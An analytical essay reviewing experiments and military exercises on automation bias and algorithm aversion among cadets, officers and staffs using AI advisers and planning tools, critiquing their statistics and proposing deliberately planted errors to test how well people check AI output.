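Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. (Lauren Kahn also co-wrote the 2024 report that describes the Tesla and Post Office cases.)

The participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the picture obscured. The first five were easier, and participants could see enough to work out the right answer.

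In eight of the nine conditions, a message after each answer gave the opinion of either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the participant could keep the first answer or switch. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, and varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing testing. In the remaining condition, the participant received no advice and went straight on to the next aircraft.

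The cadets took part in May 2025. The civilians came from an earlier run of the same experiment, which Michael Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries and published in 2024. Horowitz and Kahn had expected that people who knew least about AI would reject its advice most, that people who knew a little would trust it too much, and that these errors would level off among people who knew more. According to Kahn and colleagues, automation bias in the 2022 results followed a similar pattern. For the new comparison, they kept only civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university.

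### What the percentages are percentages of

The paper's main result is that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. These figures understate how often both groups followed wrong advice when they received it, because the trials seem to include those in which the advice was right.

Kahn and colleagues describe limiting the analysis to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but that would have left far fewer trials than the paper counts. Each cadet did five easy trials, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easy trials with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). The paper counts 516. The same calculation for civilians gives 1,560, and the paper counts 1,592. About half of the counted trials must have carried correct advice, which nobody could wrongly follow.

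| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of the half with wrong advice (approximate) | 8% | 18% |
| Counted as "algorithm aversion" | 229 | 718 |
| Share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Share of the half with correct advice (approximate) | 89% | 90% |

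A separate analysis in the paper uses only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. It estimates that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent interval 4.4 to 12.1) and civilians 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3). These are the figures to compare with other experiments. The cadets' rate is still less than half the civilians', but it amounts to about one wrong recommendation in 12 rather than one in 26.

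The aversion figures have a more serious problem, because Kahn and colleagues counted people as following the advice only if they switched to it. A cadet who correctly identifies an enemy aircraft and keeps that answer after the AI agrees is counted as rejecting correct advice, and therefore as averse to the algorithm. That would explain why the last row of the table is so high. It seems more likely that most people already had the right answer than that nine in ten refused correct advice on a task they could check for themselves.

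A real false rejection rate would cover only trials in which the AI was right and the participant's first answer was wrong. The paper's tables don't show how many such trials there were. Cadets were right 77 percent of the time in practice. If they did equally well in the easy trials, about 59 of the 258 trials with correct advice would have begun with a wrong answer. Cadets switched to the correct answer in 29 trials, so they would have refused good advice about half the time when they needed it. If their first answers were right only 60 percent of the time, they would have refused it nearly three-quarters of the time.

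So the data don't support the paper's conclusion that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, or that cadets and civilians were equally averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that people may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the adviser.

The same rule makes people look slightly better at rejecting wrong advice than they were. It counts them as having rejected bad advice even when their first answer was already wrong and the AI agreed with it, so the advice couldn't have misled them. If 77 percent of the cadets' first answers were right, the cadets followed wrong advice in about 10 percent of the cases where it could have misled them. The civilians' rate would probably rise by more, since they were right only 52 percent of the time in practice, which is hardly better than guessing.

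### Better judgment or fewer second thoughts

The cadets switched their answers less often than civilians, whatever the advice was. The paper gives two different sets of overall switching rates, but the cadets' rate was about 40 percent lower in both. Some of the cadets' advantage could therefore simply be reluctance to change an answer.

It seems to have been more than that. Cadets switched to the correct answer in about 11 percent of the trials with correct advice, and civilians did so in about 10 percent. The cadets probably had fewer mistakes to correct, so a similar rate means they used good advice at least as much as the civilians did, while following much less of the bad advice.

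West Point teaches cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this training may have helped, though they say they can't prove it. The headline of Defense One's news report on the study, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), goes further than the evidence supports, because nobody randomly assigned cadets to receive the training. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, but in the adjusted analysis, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets may have been more motivated or better at recognizing aircraft. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

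Cadets also switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of trials) than when they described it as still undergoing testing (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5 against 6.1 percent). Advisers with either description were wrong equally often, so although it is sensible to trust a tested system more, the description was no guide to accuracy in this experiment. Officers could make the same mistake of relying on a description when a supplier tells them that a tool has passed extensive tests.

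The comparison has other weaknesses. Chatbots came into wide use between the two surveys, so the civilians' attitudes to AI may be out of date. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognizing an aircraft doesn't depend on technology. That is true of the first answer, but less obviously true of the decision to believe an algorithm. They also couldn't measure omission errors, because participants who got no advice had no chance to reconsider. Cadets worked alone for a median of 12 minutes, and their only reward was a small course bonus for completing the survey, whatever their score. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

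### Strike approvals by Israeli personnel

Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech ran a larger study with a more realistic tool. They built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel. Their paper, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Its abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

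*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

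The two studies defined aversion differently, so this result is weaker support than it seems for the West Point finding that aversion is the more common error. Kahn and colleagues meant failing to switch to correct advice, while the Israeli team compared approval of AI recommendations with approval of human ones. The Israeli comparison is fairer in one way, because participants who already agreed with the machine don't distort it, but it doesn't show how many wrong recommendations people caught.

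To see why, suppose personnel approve 80 of 100 strikes recommended by human officers and 70 of 100 recommended by an AI, which makes them averse to the AI by the Israeli measure. If ten of the AI's targets are civilians it has misidentified, and the personnel can't tell which, they will on average approve seven of those ten strikes. At West Point, cadets treated AI and human advisers almost alike, so a comparison of sources would find no automation bias, yet they still followed some of the AI's wrong advice.

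The effect of detailed information is ambiguous for the same reason. Approval may have risen because explanations led people to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully, which is the abstract's interpretation, or because a fuller account made every recommendation more persuasive, including the bad ones. Researchers could test this by attaching equally detailed explanations to right and wrong recommendations. If explanations help people judge, approval should rise for the right ones and fall for the wrong ones.

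The same people might behave differently in a war. One reader of Schneier's blog quoted a passage from the paper about reports that operators approved suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, in as little as 20 seconds, and wondered whether participants had been more careful because researchers were watching. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders made much of the decision before any individual officer saw a target, and an experiment on individual officers would not capture that part.

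Workload also matters, because an officer who takes care over a few recommendations in an experiment may not take the same care over the fortieth of the day. Shereshevsky illustrates the change in scale that AI brings by contrasting a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day.

### Labels that Australian cadets ignored

Researchers in Australia tested whether an AI's labels changed officer cadets' decisions to shoot (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). Each cadet played a gunner protecting colleagues 500 meters away and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a person appeared with either a weapon or a harmless object, and the cadet could click to shoot. Some clips had on-screen labels like those of object-recognition software, and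 in some of these clips the labels were wrong.

The labels made no significant difference for the first 54 cadets, who saw clear footage. The researchers suspected that these cadets could see too well to need help, so they darkened and blurred the footage for another 27. The labels still made no significant difference.

| Share of correct decisions | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
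| Correct label | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| Wrong label | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| No label | 78.2% | 66.7% |

(The paper presents these as results for one of its two series of clips, but they average to its totals for both.)

With blurred footage, cadets did slightly better with wrong labels than with correct ones, almost certainly by chance. There were only about 108 clips of each kind, so the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 15 points in favor of wrong labels to 9 points in favor of correct ones. The experiment rules out a very large effect like the one seen in Skitka's students, but it could have missed a moderate one.

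The cadets did need help in one series, where the harmless item was an unusually shaped camera. When a person in military clothing held it in clear footage, cadets correctly held fire only an estimated 32 percent of the time. When the person held a rifle, they made the right decision an estimated 94 percent of the time. A believable "camera" label should have been valuable in this series, but the statistical model showed no benefit from correct labels.

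Cadets' decisions to withhold fire were right more often than their decisions to shoot, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude from this that cadets tended to hesitate before shooting. But the difference seems to be evidence of the opposite, that they shot too readily. People who shoot too readily hold fire only in the clearest cases, so they are nearly always right when they do, while many of their shots are mistakes.

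Cadets remained confident even when they were wrong. When the footage was blurred, they said that 45 percent of the wrong labels had made their decisions worse and 38 percent of the correct ones had made them better, but the results show no measurable effect of either. Asking officers whether an AI influenced them is therefore a poor substitute for comparing their decisions with and without it.

The researchers had also told the cadets that the labels could be wrong. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that this warning may have led some cadets to ignore the labels. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the AI after the first mistake they noticed. The labels were wrong about half the time, so most cadets would have had the chance to notice a mistake early on.

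### What officers say they would trust

Surveys can reach more senior people, but they usually measure opinions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey that asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about imaginary AI systems with different features. The officers trusted the AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, stayed under some human control and had international oversight.

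These are reasonable preferences, and Lushenko takes the results as evidence against the claim that military personnel defer uncritically to machines. But the officers were judging descriptions of systems and never had to accept or reject a wrong recommendation from one. The pilots in Mosier's experiment also gave sensible answers on a questionnaire, but their answers did not match what they had just done.

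### Why cadets resisted advice that pilots followed

The order of events is probably part of the explanation. At West Point, participants answered before they saw any advice, and the screen then reminded them of their answer. To follow the AI, they had to admit a mistake. Skitka's students, and those of Layton's pilots who had the automatic planner, saw the machine's suggestion while they were still deciding what to do. The West Point experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much the order mattered.

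The Australian cadets saw the labels while they were deciding and ignored them anyway, so order can't be the whole explanation. They could also see for themselves what they were judging. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a task in which enemy combatants were hard to tell from civilians, and concluded that people trusted the AI too much. People may rely on a machine more as their own evidence gets worse. The labels still had no clear effect when the Australian footage was blurred, which is some evidence against this, but the sample was small. A staff officer judging an enemy's intentions from dozens of reports has much weaker evidence than someone looking at a tail fin.

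High stakes may make people either more or less likely to follow a machine's advice, depending on which choice feels safer. When a strike could kill many civilians, the cautious choice is to refuse, and the Israeli participants refused the AI more often than they refused human officers. For Mosier's pilots, shutting down the engine may have felt like the cautious choice. An experiment could test this idea by having the AI wrongly advise against a strike or wrongly report that an engine is healthy. If people mainly want to be cautious, they should accept that kind of bad advice more readily.

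The adviser's reliability matters most in applying these results to current AI. In both the West Point and the Australian experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. On a question with two possible answers, such advice is no better than chance, so ignoring it is the right policy.

Suppose a person is right with probability h and the adviser with probability a, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the adviser is right is

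a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)].

A cadet who is right 77 percent of the time should keep the first answer when an adviser that is right half the time disagrees, because the adviser will be right in only 23 percent of their disagreements. If the adviser is right 95 percent of the time, it will be right in 85 percent of their disagreements, and a cadet with no time to check should usually switch. Keeping the first answer protected people in these experiments, but it would cause most of their errors with the more accurate adviser.

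People seem to adjust to the adviser they have. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The 8 percent error rate at West Point, measured with an adviser that was wrong half the time, may therefore underestimate the rate among officers who have used a good system for months.

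Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend setting the AI's reliability at 80 percent in future experiments. This would be a much better test for people as accurate as the West Point cadets, who would be right 80 percent of the time if they always followed the AI and 77 percent if they always ignored it. They could do much better only by working out when the AI was wrong.

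## Staff exercises that use AI planning tools

In the experiments with cadets, researchers decided when the machine would be wrong. Military staffs have meanwhile begun planning with real AI tools, which make unscripted mistakes. Published accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe tools that worked much faster than people and sometimes produced better plans. None mentions organizers planting an error to see whether the staff would catch it.

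### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) brings programmers and air battle managers together in Las Vegas for about two weeks. Battle managers direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The programmers watch them work, build a tool for one part of the job and test it with them in simulated missions.

In the first sprint, in April 2025, battle managers worked through a scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software, according to ExecutiveGov. That order favors the software, because people have had some practice by the second run.

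The second sprint covered choosing weapons for targets already identified. The third covered complete plans, or courses of action, for problems such as an airstrike or the protection of a disabled Navy ship. The figures for the second sprint come from officials quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* and DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The figures for the third come from Henley's Air Force account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

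| | Second sprint, July 2025 | Third sprint, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time people took | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time the AI took | About 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Quality of people's plans | Error rate similar to the software's | 48% viable |
| Quality of the AI's plans | About 70% valid for one company | 97% viable for the best tool |

In the second sprint, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, about 90 per problem would be invalid. The battle managers saw ranked lists, so the validity rate of the top few options matters most, but officials did not report it. The software often gave reasons for its rankings, which made the battle managers more confident.

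A Space Force general who took part cited an infrared-guided weapon for a target under cloud as an example of a bad option. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognize a message. So the participants noticed some errors, but they were there partly to help the programmers find them, and an officer using a finished tool has less reason to look for errors.

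The third sprint could not fully test whether the tools had learned to account for weather, because the simulation didn't properly include it. People used written cards to announce weather effects, such as a closed airfield, so nobody had to notice the weather itself.

The gap between 97 and 48 percent may also partly reflect how the experiment was set up. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, told Breaking Defense that the organizers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*). Participants had about 20 pages to read beforehand and one hour to solve the problems, and one was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing data so that its software could use it. The comparison is also between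 the best of several tools and people in general. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The organizers monitored the AI's output for hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant content, and saw none. Because the organizers did the checking, this result doesn't show whether the battle managers would have noticed a hallucination. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, was skeptical at first but came to trust the tools more, although she called some of their output "about 80% solutions." It is sensible to trust a good tool more, but someone still has to find the problems in the other 20 percent.

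In May 2026, the Air Force linked one AI function that identified objects to a second that matched weapons or sensors to them and a third that wrote plans. One battle manager said his team could now finish five or six tasks in the time it once needed for one, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*. The analysis was unfinished and officials gave no error rates. Those rates matter more when tools are linked. If each step were right 97 percent of the time and the errors were independent, all three would be right only about 91 percent of the time (0.97³). A misidentified object could also be hard to notice by the third step, because the plan would fit the wrong identification.

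Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* describes another sprint, held in July 2026. Researchers measured how the crews carried out the process and coped with the workload. Ohlund wants later sprints to pose ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would come closer to testing judgment. But a staff can weigh an ambiguous problem well and still fail to notice that a piece of information is false.

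### Two students against fourteen

At the US Army's Command and General Staff College, a group of 14 students competed against a pair who used AI. The task was mission analysis, in which a staff works out what its orders require, what it lacks and what the enemy might do. The 14 students took about five hours to produce a briefing, or about 70 hours of labor. The pair spent an hour setting up AI agents on Vantage, a Palantir data platform, and another hour producing the same kind of briefing, for a total of four hours of labor.

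*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the AI briefing was 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams. The article, by an instructor and a student at the college, doesn't say who scored the briefings or how they arrived at the percentages.

The 60 percent score is hard to interpret because this kind of scoring treats the human briefing as the correct answer. If both teams misread an order in the same way, the mistake counts as a match. Any improvement the AI team made on the students' work should lower its score, yet the article praises the AI's mission statements for being clearer than the students'.

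The comparison did expose some gaps. The AI could describe terrain but couldn't draw the maps, and its briefing left out items such as risk assessments because the pair hadn't asked for them properly. Anyone with the other team's briefing could see that something was missing. A real staff of two would have no second briefing to compare, and might not notice a missing risk assessment as easily as a false number.

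The way the pair connected the agents would also have made some errors hard to catch. The last agent turned the others' output into slides without access to the original orders, so if an earlier agent had dropped a restriction, the last one would have had nothing to check its slides against. The article says that people must validate the results, but the two hours include no separate time for this.

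The college has also used AI to help run an exercise. In a two-week practicum, 61 students played a division staff, and one medical service officer with little targeting experience made up the control cell that represented the corps above them. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes how an AI wrote the corps' updates, including intelligence reports and assessments of damage to enemy targets. Such reports averaged 20 pages, whereas in earlier years they had rarely exceeded three.

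The article warns that AI can write plausible but false damage assessments. The students in this exercise would have had little chance of catching one, because the AI's report was often the only account of what had happened in the invented war. The instructors also fed the AI's summaries back to it as reference material, so an early mistake could have shaped later reports. With a separate written record of what was true, the instructors could have caught such mistakes and turned a few of them into deliberate tests.

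The Marine Corps' staff college found that students turned to AI mostly when they were working outside their expertise. It gave a small number of students a language model during four planning exercises in 2024–25. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports that an artillery officer was much keener to use the model when he was playing a logistics or information planner. That makes sense, since it could teach him more in those roles, but an artillery officer is also less likely to notice a wrong fuel estimate than a wrong firing range. The college relied on surveys and usage records, which can't show how many mistakes the students accepted.

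### A flawed plan at the Army War College

On 18 July 2025, a team at the Army War College was playing a war game set in the Pacific, as part of a course for officers who serve on the staffs of theater armies, the headquarters that run Army operations across a region. The team had Donovan, a Scale AI planning assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The organizers had discouraged the team from using it at the beginning because of problems in an earlier game. As soon as the organizers allowed its use, the players asked Donovan for a solution.

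Donovan's plan looked valid but required resources the team didn't have. The players noticed this thirty minutes into the game. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report in *AI Command and Staff* that one player still deferred to the tool, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

Although nobody planted this error, it's the closest thing in these trials to a test of scrutiny, because the observers recorded how the players responded to bad advice. The players caught the error, but slowly. In the invented exercise with the thirty tanks, the reserve had to leave within 15 minutes, so catching the error after half an hour would have counted as missing it.

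Wilcox and Metcalf see the remark as automation bias. If they're right, the case is unusual, because this player kept trusting the machine after seeing the evidence against it, whereas Skitka's students had probably never looked at such evidence. But the player may only have been explaining how the team came to accept the plan. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. It consists of one team and one error, with no record of how the team treated good advice.

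Wilcox and Metcalf also describe an exercise on 1 July in which new Army strategists wrote policy responses to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, and the exercise's lead facilitator spotted the gap. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason its way to an unforeseen consideration. One exercise with GPT-4o can't support such a broad claim, and it is very little evidence about later models. It does show how people and a tool can miss the same thing, since a student who used Donovan to check the proposal would have been reassured despite the gap.

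The earlier game, in May 2025, had exposed more basic faults. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that Donovan gave plausible answers about movement times without calculating them, reasoned poorly about geography, and lost track of earlier exchanges. The college's war-gaming staff identified these faults while evaluating the tool. The report doesn't show how many wrong movement times the players would have accepted on their own.

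### A brigade order drafted from a conversation

The 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI under more realistic conditions, during a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three captains on its staff described the results in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute.

An Army brigade produced three complete orders, each in about 23 hours, by having AI draft them from the staff's spoken planning. For a defensive operation, the lead planner talked through the plan at a map for 20 minutes while intelligence and fire support officers added details. Software transcribed the conversation, and 30 minutes later an AI tool had turned it into a draft order in the Army's standard format. The officers worked out the plans themselves and used AI mainly to extract tasks from the orders of higher headquarters, write drafts and keep documents consistent. The brigade's executive officer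 also had an AI write awkward questions about the plan for the staff to answer.

The drafts contained wrong unit names, reversed phase lines (the lines on a map that coordinate an advance) and names of control measures that were not in the original order. Some travel times were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains write that any of these errors could have led to units missing a meeting or firing on each other. The section chiefs caught the errors, and the captains attribute this to training and discipline.

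The section chiefs evidently did check under pressure. But the captains give no count of the errors, and they could list only those that somebody found, so we can't tell from the article how many the chiefs missed.

A brigade could estimate what it missed without planting anything. Two officers would review the same draft separately, and a third would compare their lists. If the first finds *a* errors, the second finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

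N ≈ (a × b) / m.

If one officer finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and eight of them are the same, the estimated total is 15. Together they found 14, so they probably missed about one. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate tends to be too low because both officers will find the obvious errors and may miss the subtle ones.

The brigade's job was also easier than judging a plan that an AI generated, because the officers had just discussed the operation and knew what the order was supposed to contain. A section chief who remembers choosing a phase line will notice when it is reversed, but might not notice that an AI had chosen the wrong hill.

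### Scoring the tool or scoring the staff

Apart from the accident with Donovan and the brigade's list of corrections, these trials mostly measured how good the AI's output was and how quickly it arrived. The second DASH sprint compared people working alone with people using the tools. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the sprint measured speed, quantity and quality, and the evaluators wanted to know whether the tools led to more effective decisions. But a good result from people and tools together doesn't show how carefully the people checked the AI's output.

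Suppose two staffs each review 100 plans from a tool that is right 97 percent of the time. One approves everything and ends up with 97 good plans. The other catches two of the three bad ones, has them redone and ends up with 99. The second staff is much better at catching errors, but researchers would need to compare about 770 plans from each staff to reliably detect the two-point difference in results. If they instead gave each staff ten bad plans among the good ones, the first would approve all ten and the second would reject six or seven, so a single afternoon might be enough to detect the difference.

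The better an AI planning tool is, the less the overall results show about how carefully staff check its advice. This is a problem for the Air Force because its most impressive result, the 97 percent, came from a tool good enough that a careless staff would do almost as well as a careful one.

Organizers already have opportunities to plant errors. Military Times (October 2025) described a war game at the US Army headquarters for southern Europe and Africa in which the staff used Maven, an AI-enabled system that also supports targeting. Facilitators introduced events and discussed the players' responses afterwards. The article doesn't mention false output from Maven among those events, but the facilitators could have added some with little change to the format.

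### Proposals to plant wrong AI output

Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, comes close to proposing such tests in another article for the Modern War Institute. He wants the Army to study soldiers using AI at its combat training centers and in staff college war games, because laboratory studies can't reproduce the fatigue and danger of combat. Researchers would vary stress, sleep loss or the pace of work. They would also vary how the AI presents its advice, for example as a ranked list or with a confidence score, and see how soldiers' responses change.

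Hay adds that units should practice working when the AI's output is unavailable, manipulated or simply incorrect, much as they practice navigating without GPS. The comparison is only partly right, because users can see that a GPS screen is blank but usually get no warning that AI output is incorrect. Hay doesn't explain how to plant such output in an exercise or score the unit's response.

In a NASA experiment that Hay cites, crews whose electronic checklists gave automated cues talked less among themselves before acting than crews with paper checklists. Observers in a headquarters could record whether AI recommendations also reduce discussion among staff. A drop in discussion would be an early sign of trouble even if nobody made a mistake during the exercise.

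Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners "break models in training" before relying on them in operations, so that they see the faults for themselves. This would teach planners what kinds of error to expect, but it would not measure whether they notice errors when they aren't trying to break anything. Students in a wargame described in Small Wars Journal (2026) received two hours of instruction on writing prompts and on overriding the AI. This is also useful preparation, but it tells students that they may need to override the AI.

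Neither proposal cites a staff exercise in 2025 or 2026 that had planted wrong AI output. One may well have taken place unreported, since headquarters publish little about their exercises. Defense One (2026) found "scant evidence" that the Pentagon was acting to keep AI users sharp, or even monitoring how AI affected them. A former senior official who had worked on putting AI into combat settings suggested that the pace of deployment might explain this.

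The Air Force could run a good test with material it already has. Evaluators must have judged one tool's plans individually to calculate that 97 percent were viable. They could mix the bad plans from several tools with good ones, hide the verdicts and ask a fresh group of battle managers which plans they would use. Because the errors would be real, nobody could object that an instructor had made them too subtle or too obvious.

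### Lost time, distrust and errors that go out of date

A missed error can waste days of training, as in the example of the altered fuel figure. An exercise controller could avoid this by inserting three errors in a draft order, letting the section chiefs review it as usual, and correcting any they miss before the order goes to the battalions. The chiefs have to review the draft anyway, so this might add only minutes. It would test only how well they review documents, not whether they would doubt an urgent recommendation in the middle of a battle.

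Planted errors could also teach people to distrust a good tool. The War Zone describes tests several years ago by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which at least one fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. According to the headline of Tucker's *Will airmen trust AI?* (2026), the Air Force's future plans depend on that trust.

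This objection has some force, particularly if an exercise plants errors far more often than the tool would make them. An officer who sees four bad plans in twenty may reasonably conclude that the tool is unreliable. In the debriefing, organizers should therefore say which errors they planted and give the tool's real error rate, if known. They should also track the false rejection rate during the exercise and when people next use the tool, because a rate that rises and stays high means the exercise has done harm.

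Officers may still distrust an AI planning tool when exercises leave its errors out. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that when nobody has mapped how a model fails, people learn not to trust it and then work around it. An officer who knows that a tool extracts tasks well but estimates travel times poorly can rely on its task lists and check its travel times.

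The hardest objection to answer is that planted errors go out of date. Donovan couldn't calculate movement times in May 2025, but an exercise that copied this fault today would test people against a weakness that newer tools may not have. Kane and Chaudhry's article shows how quickly this happens. In August 2026 they supported their warning with hallucination rates of 27 to 85 percent from a benchmark published in April 2025, which can't describe models released since.

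The Pentagon's AI strategy reportedly requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. Planners of a no-notice joint exercise finish the events list about three months ahead, so the staff could be using a different model by the time the exercise starts. In May 2026, the Pentagon increased the number of companies whose models it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, so two headquarters might be using different models on the same day.

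As models improve, some scripted errors should stay realistic longer than others. A better model will calculate travel times correctly, but it will still produce a bad plan if its input lists a destroyed bridge as standing. Errors that come from stale reports, missing notices or unstated fuel limits depend less on which model the staff uses. Organizers would get longer-lasting results by corrupting the tool's inputs and letting the current model write the recommendation. They would need to test this before the exercise, because a good model might detect the contradiction and warn the staff.

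### Maven in the 2026 war with Iran

Military staffs are already conducting the kind of operations that these exercises should prepare them for. During Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that was under way by 28 February 2026, US Central Command used Anthropic's AI model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the *Washington Post*, write that it helped generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than twice the tempo of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also cite Pentagon data for 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, and a book about Maven for a figure of 5,000 targets in one day.

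These figures measure different things, because a target on a ranked list has not yet been approved, and an approved target may never be struck. So 1,000 targets in a day doesn't mean that officers approved one every 86 seconds or show how long anyone spent on each.

The pace alone doesn't show whether the checks were careful or hurried, because the time available for each target depends on how many people shared the work. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, 1,000 targets need about 333 hours of checking, which 14 officer posts staffed around the clock could finish in a day. At 5,000 targets a day, it would take about 70 posts, which a large command could fill. With only five posts, each target would get about seven minutes on the first day and less than a minute and a half at the higher rate.

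These accounts also don't show how many of the AI's suggestions officers rejected, how many suggestions were wrong, or whether the officers consulted anything outside Maven. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments with pilots and students give good reason to take that warning seriously, but it concerns what could happen and isn't evidence of how officers behaved during the war.

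A deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, has also become part of the argument over AI targeting. AI's role in the strike is disputed, and Central Command's use of Maven in the campaign doesn't settle it. To count Minab as a failure of human checking, investigators would have to establish that an AI system recommended or endorsed the target, that its advice was wrong, and that the people who approved the strike relied on it when they could have discovered the error. The school might instead have been hit because of an error in human intelligence, a weapon that missed, or a decision in which AI had no part. Each would call for a different remedy, and until the facts are public, Minab shouldn't be used as evidence of how well people scrutinize AI advice.

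The DASH sprints partly resemble this kind of work. About 20 problems in an hour, equivalent to 480 in a day, is a demanding pace for a small crew. But an hour is much shorter than 38 days, and the participants knew that no one would die if they were wrong. The second sprint also began with targets already identified, so a battle manager could get full marks for choosing the ideal weapon even if the target was the wrong building.

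The May 2026 experiment added identification to the chain, which allows a better test. Its organizers could include a warehouse that the database lists as an ammunition store, although a charity took it over last year and a recent photograph shows aid trucks outside. They could place it late in a long shift, among dozens of real military targets with equally clear photographs, and record whether anyone opened the warehouse photograph before approving the strike.
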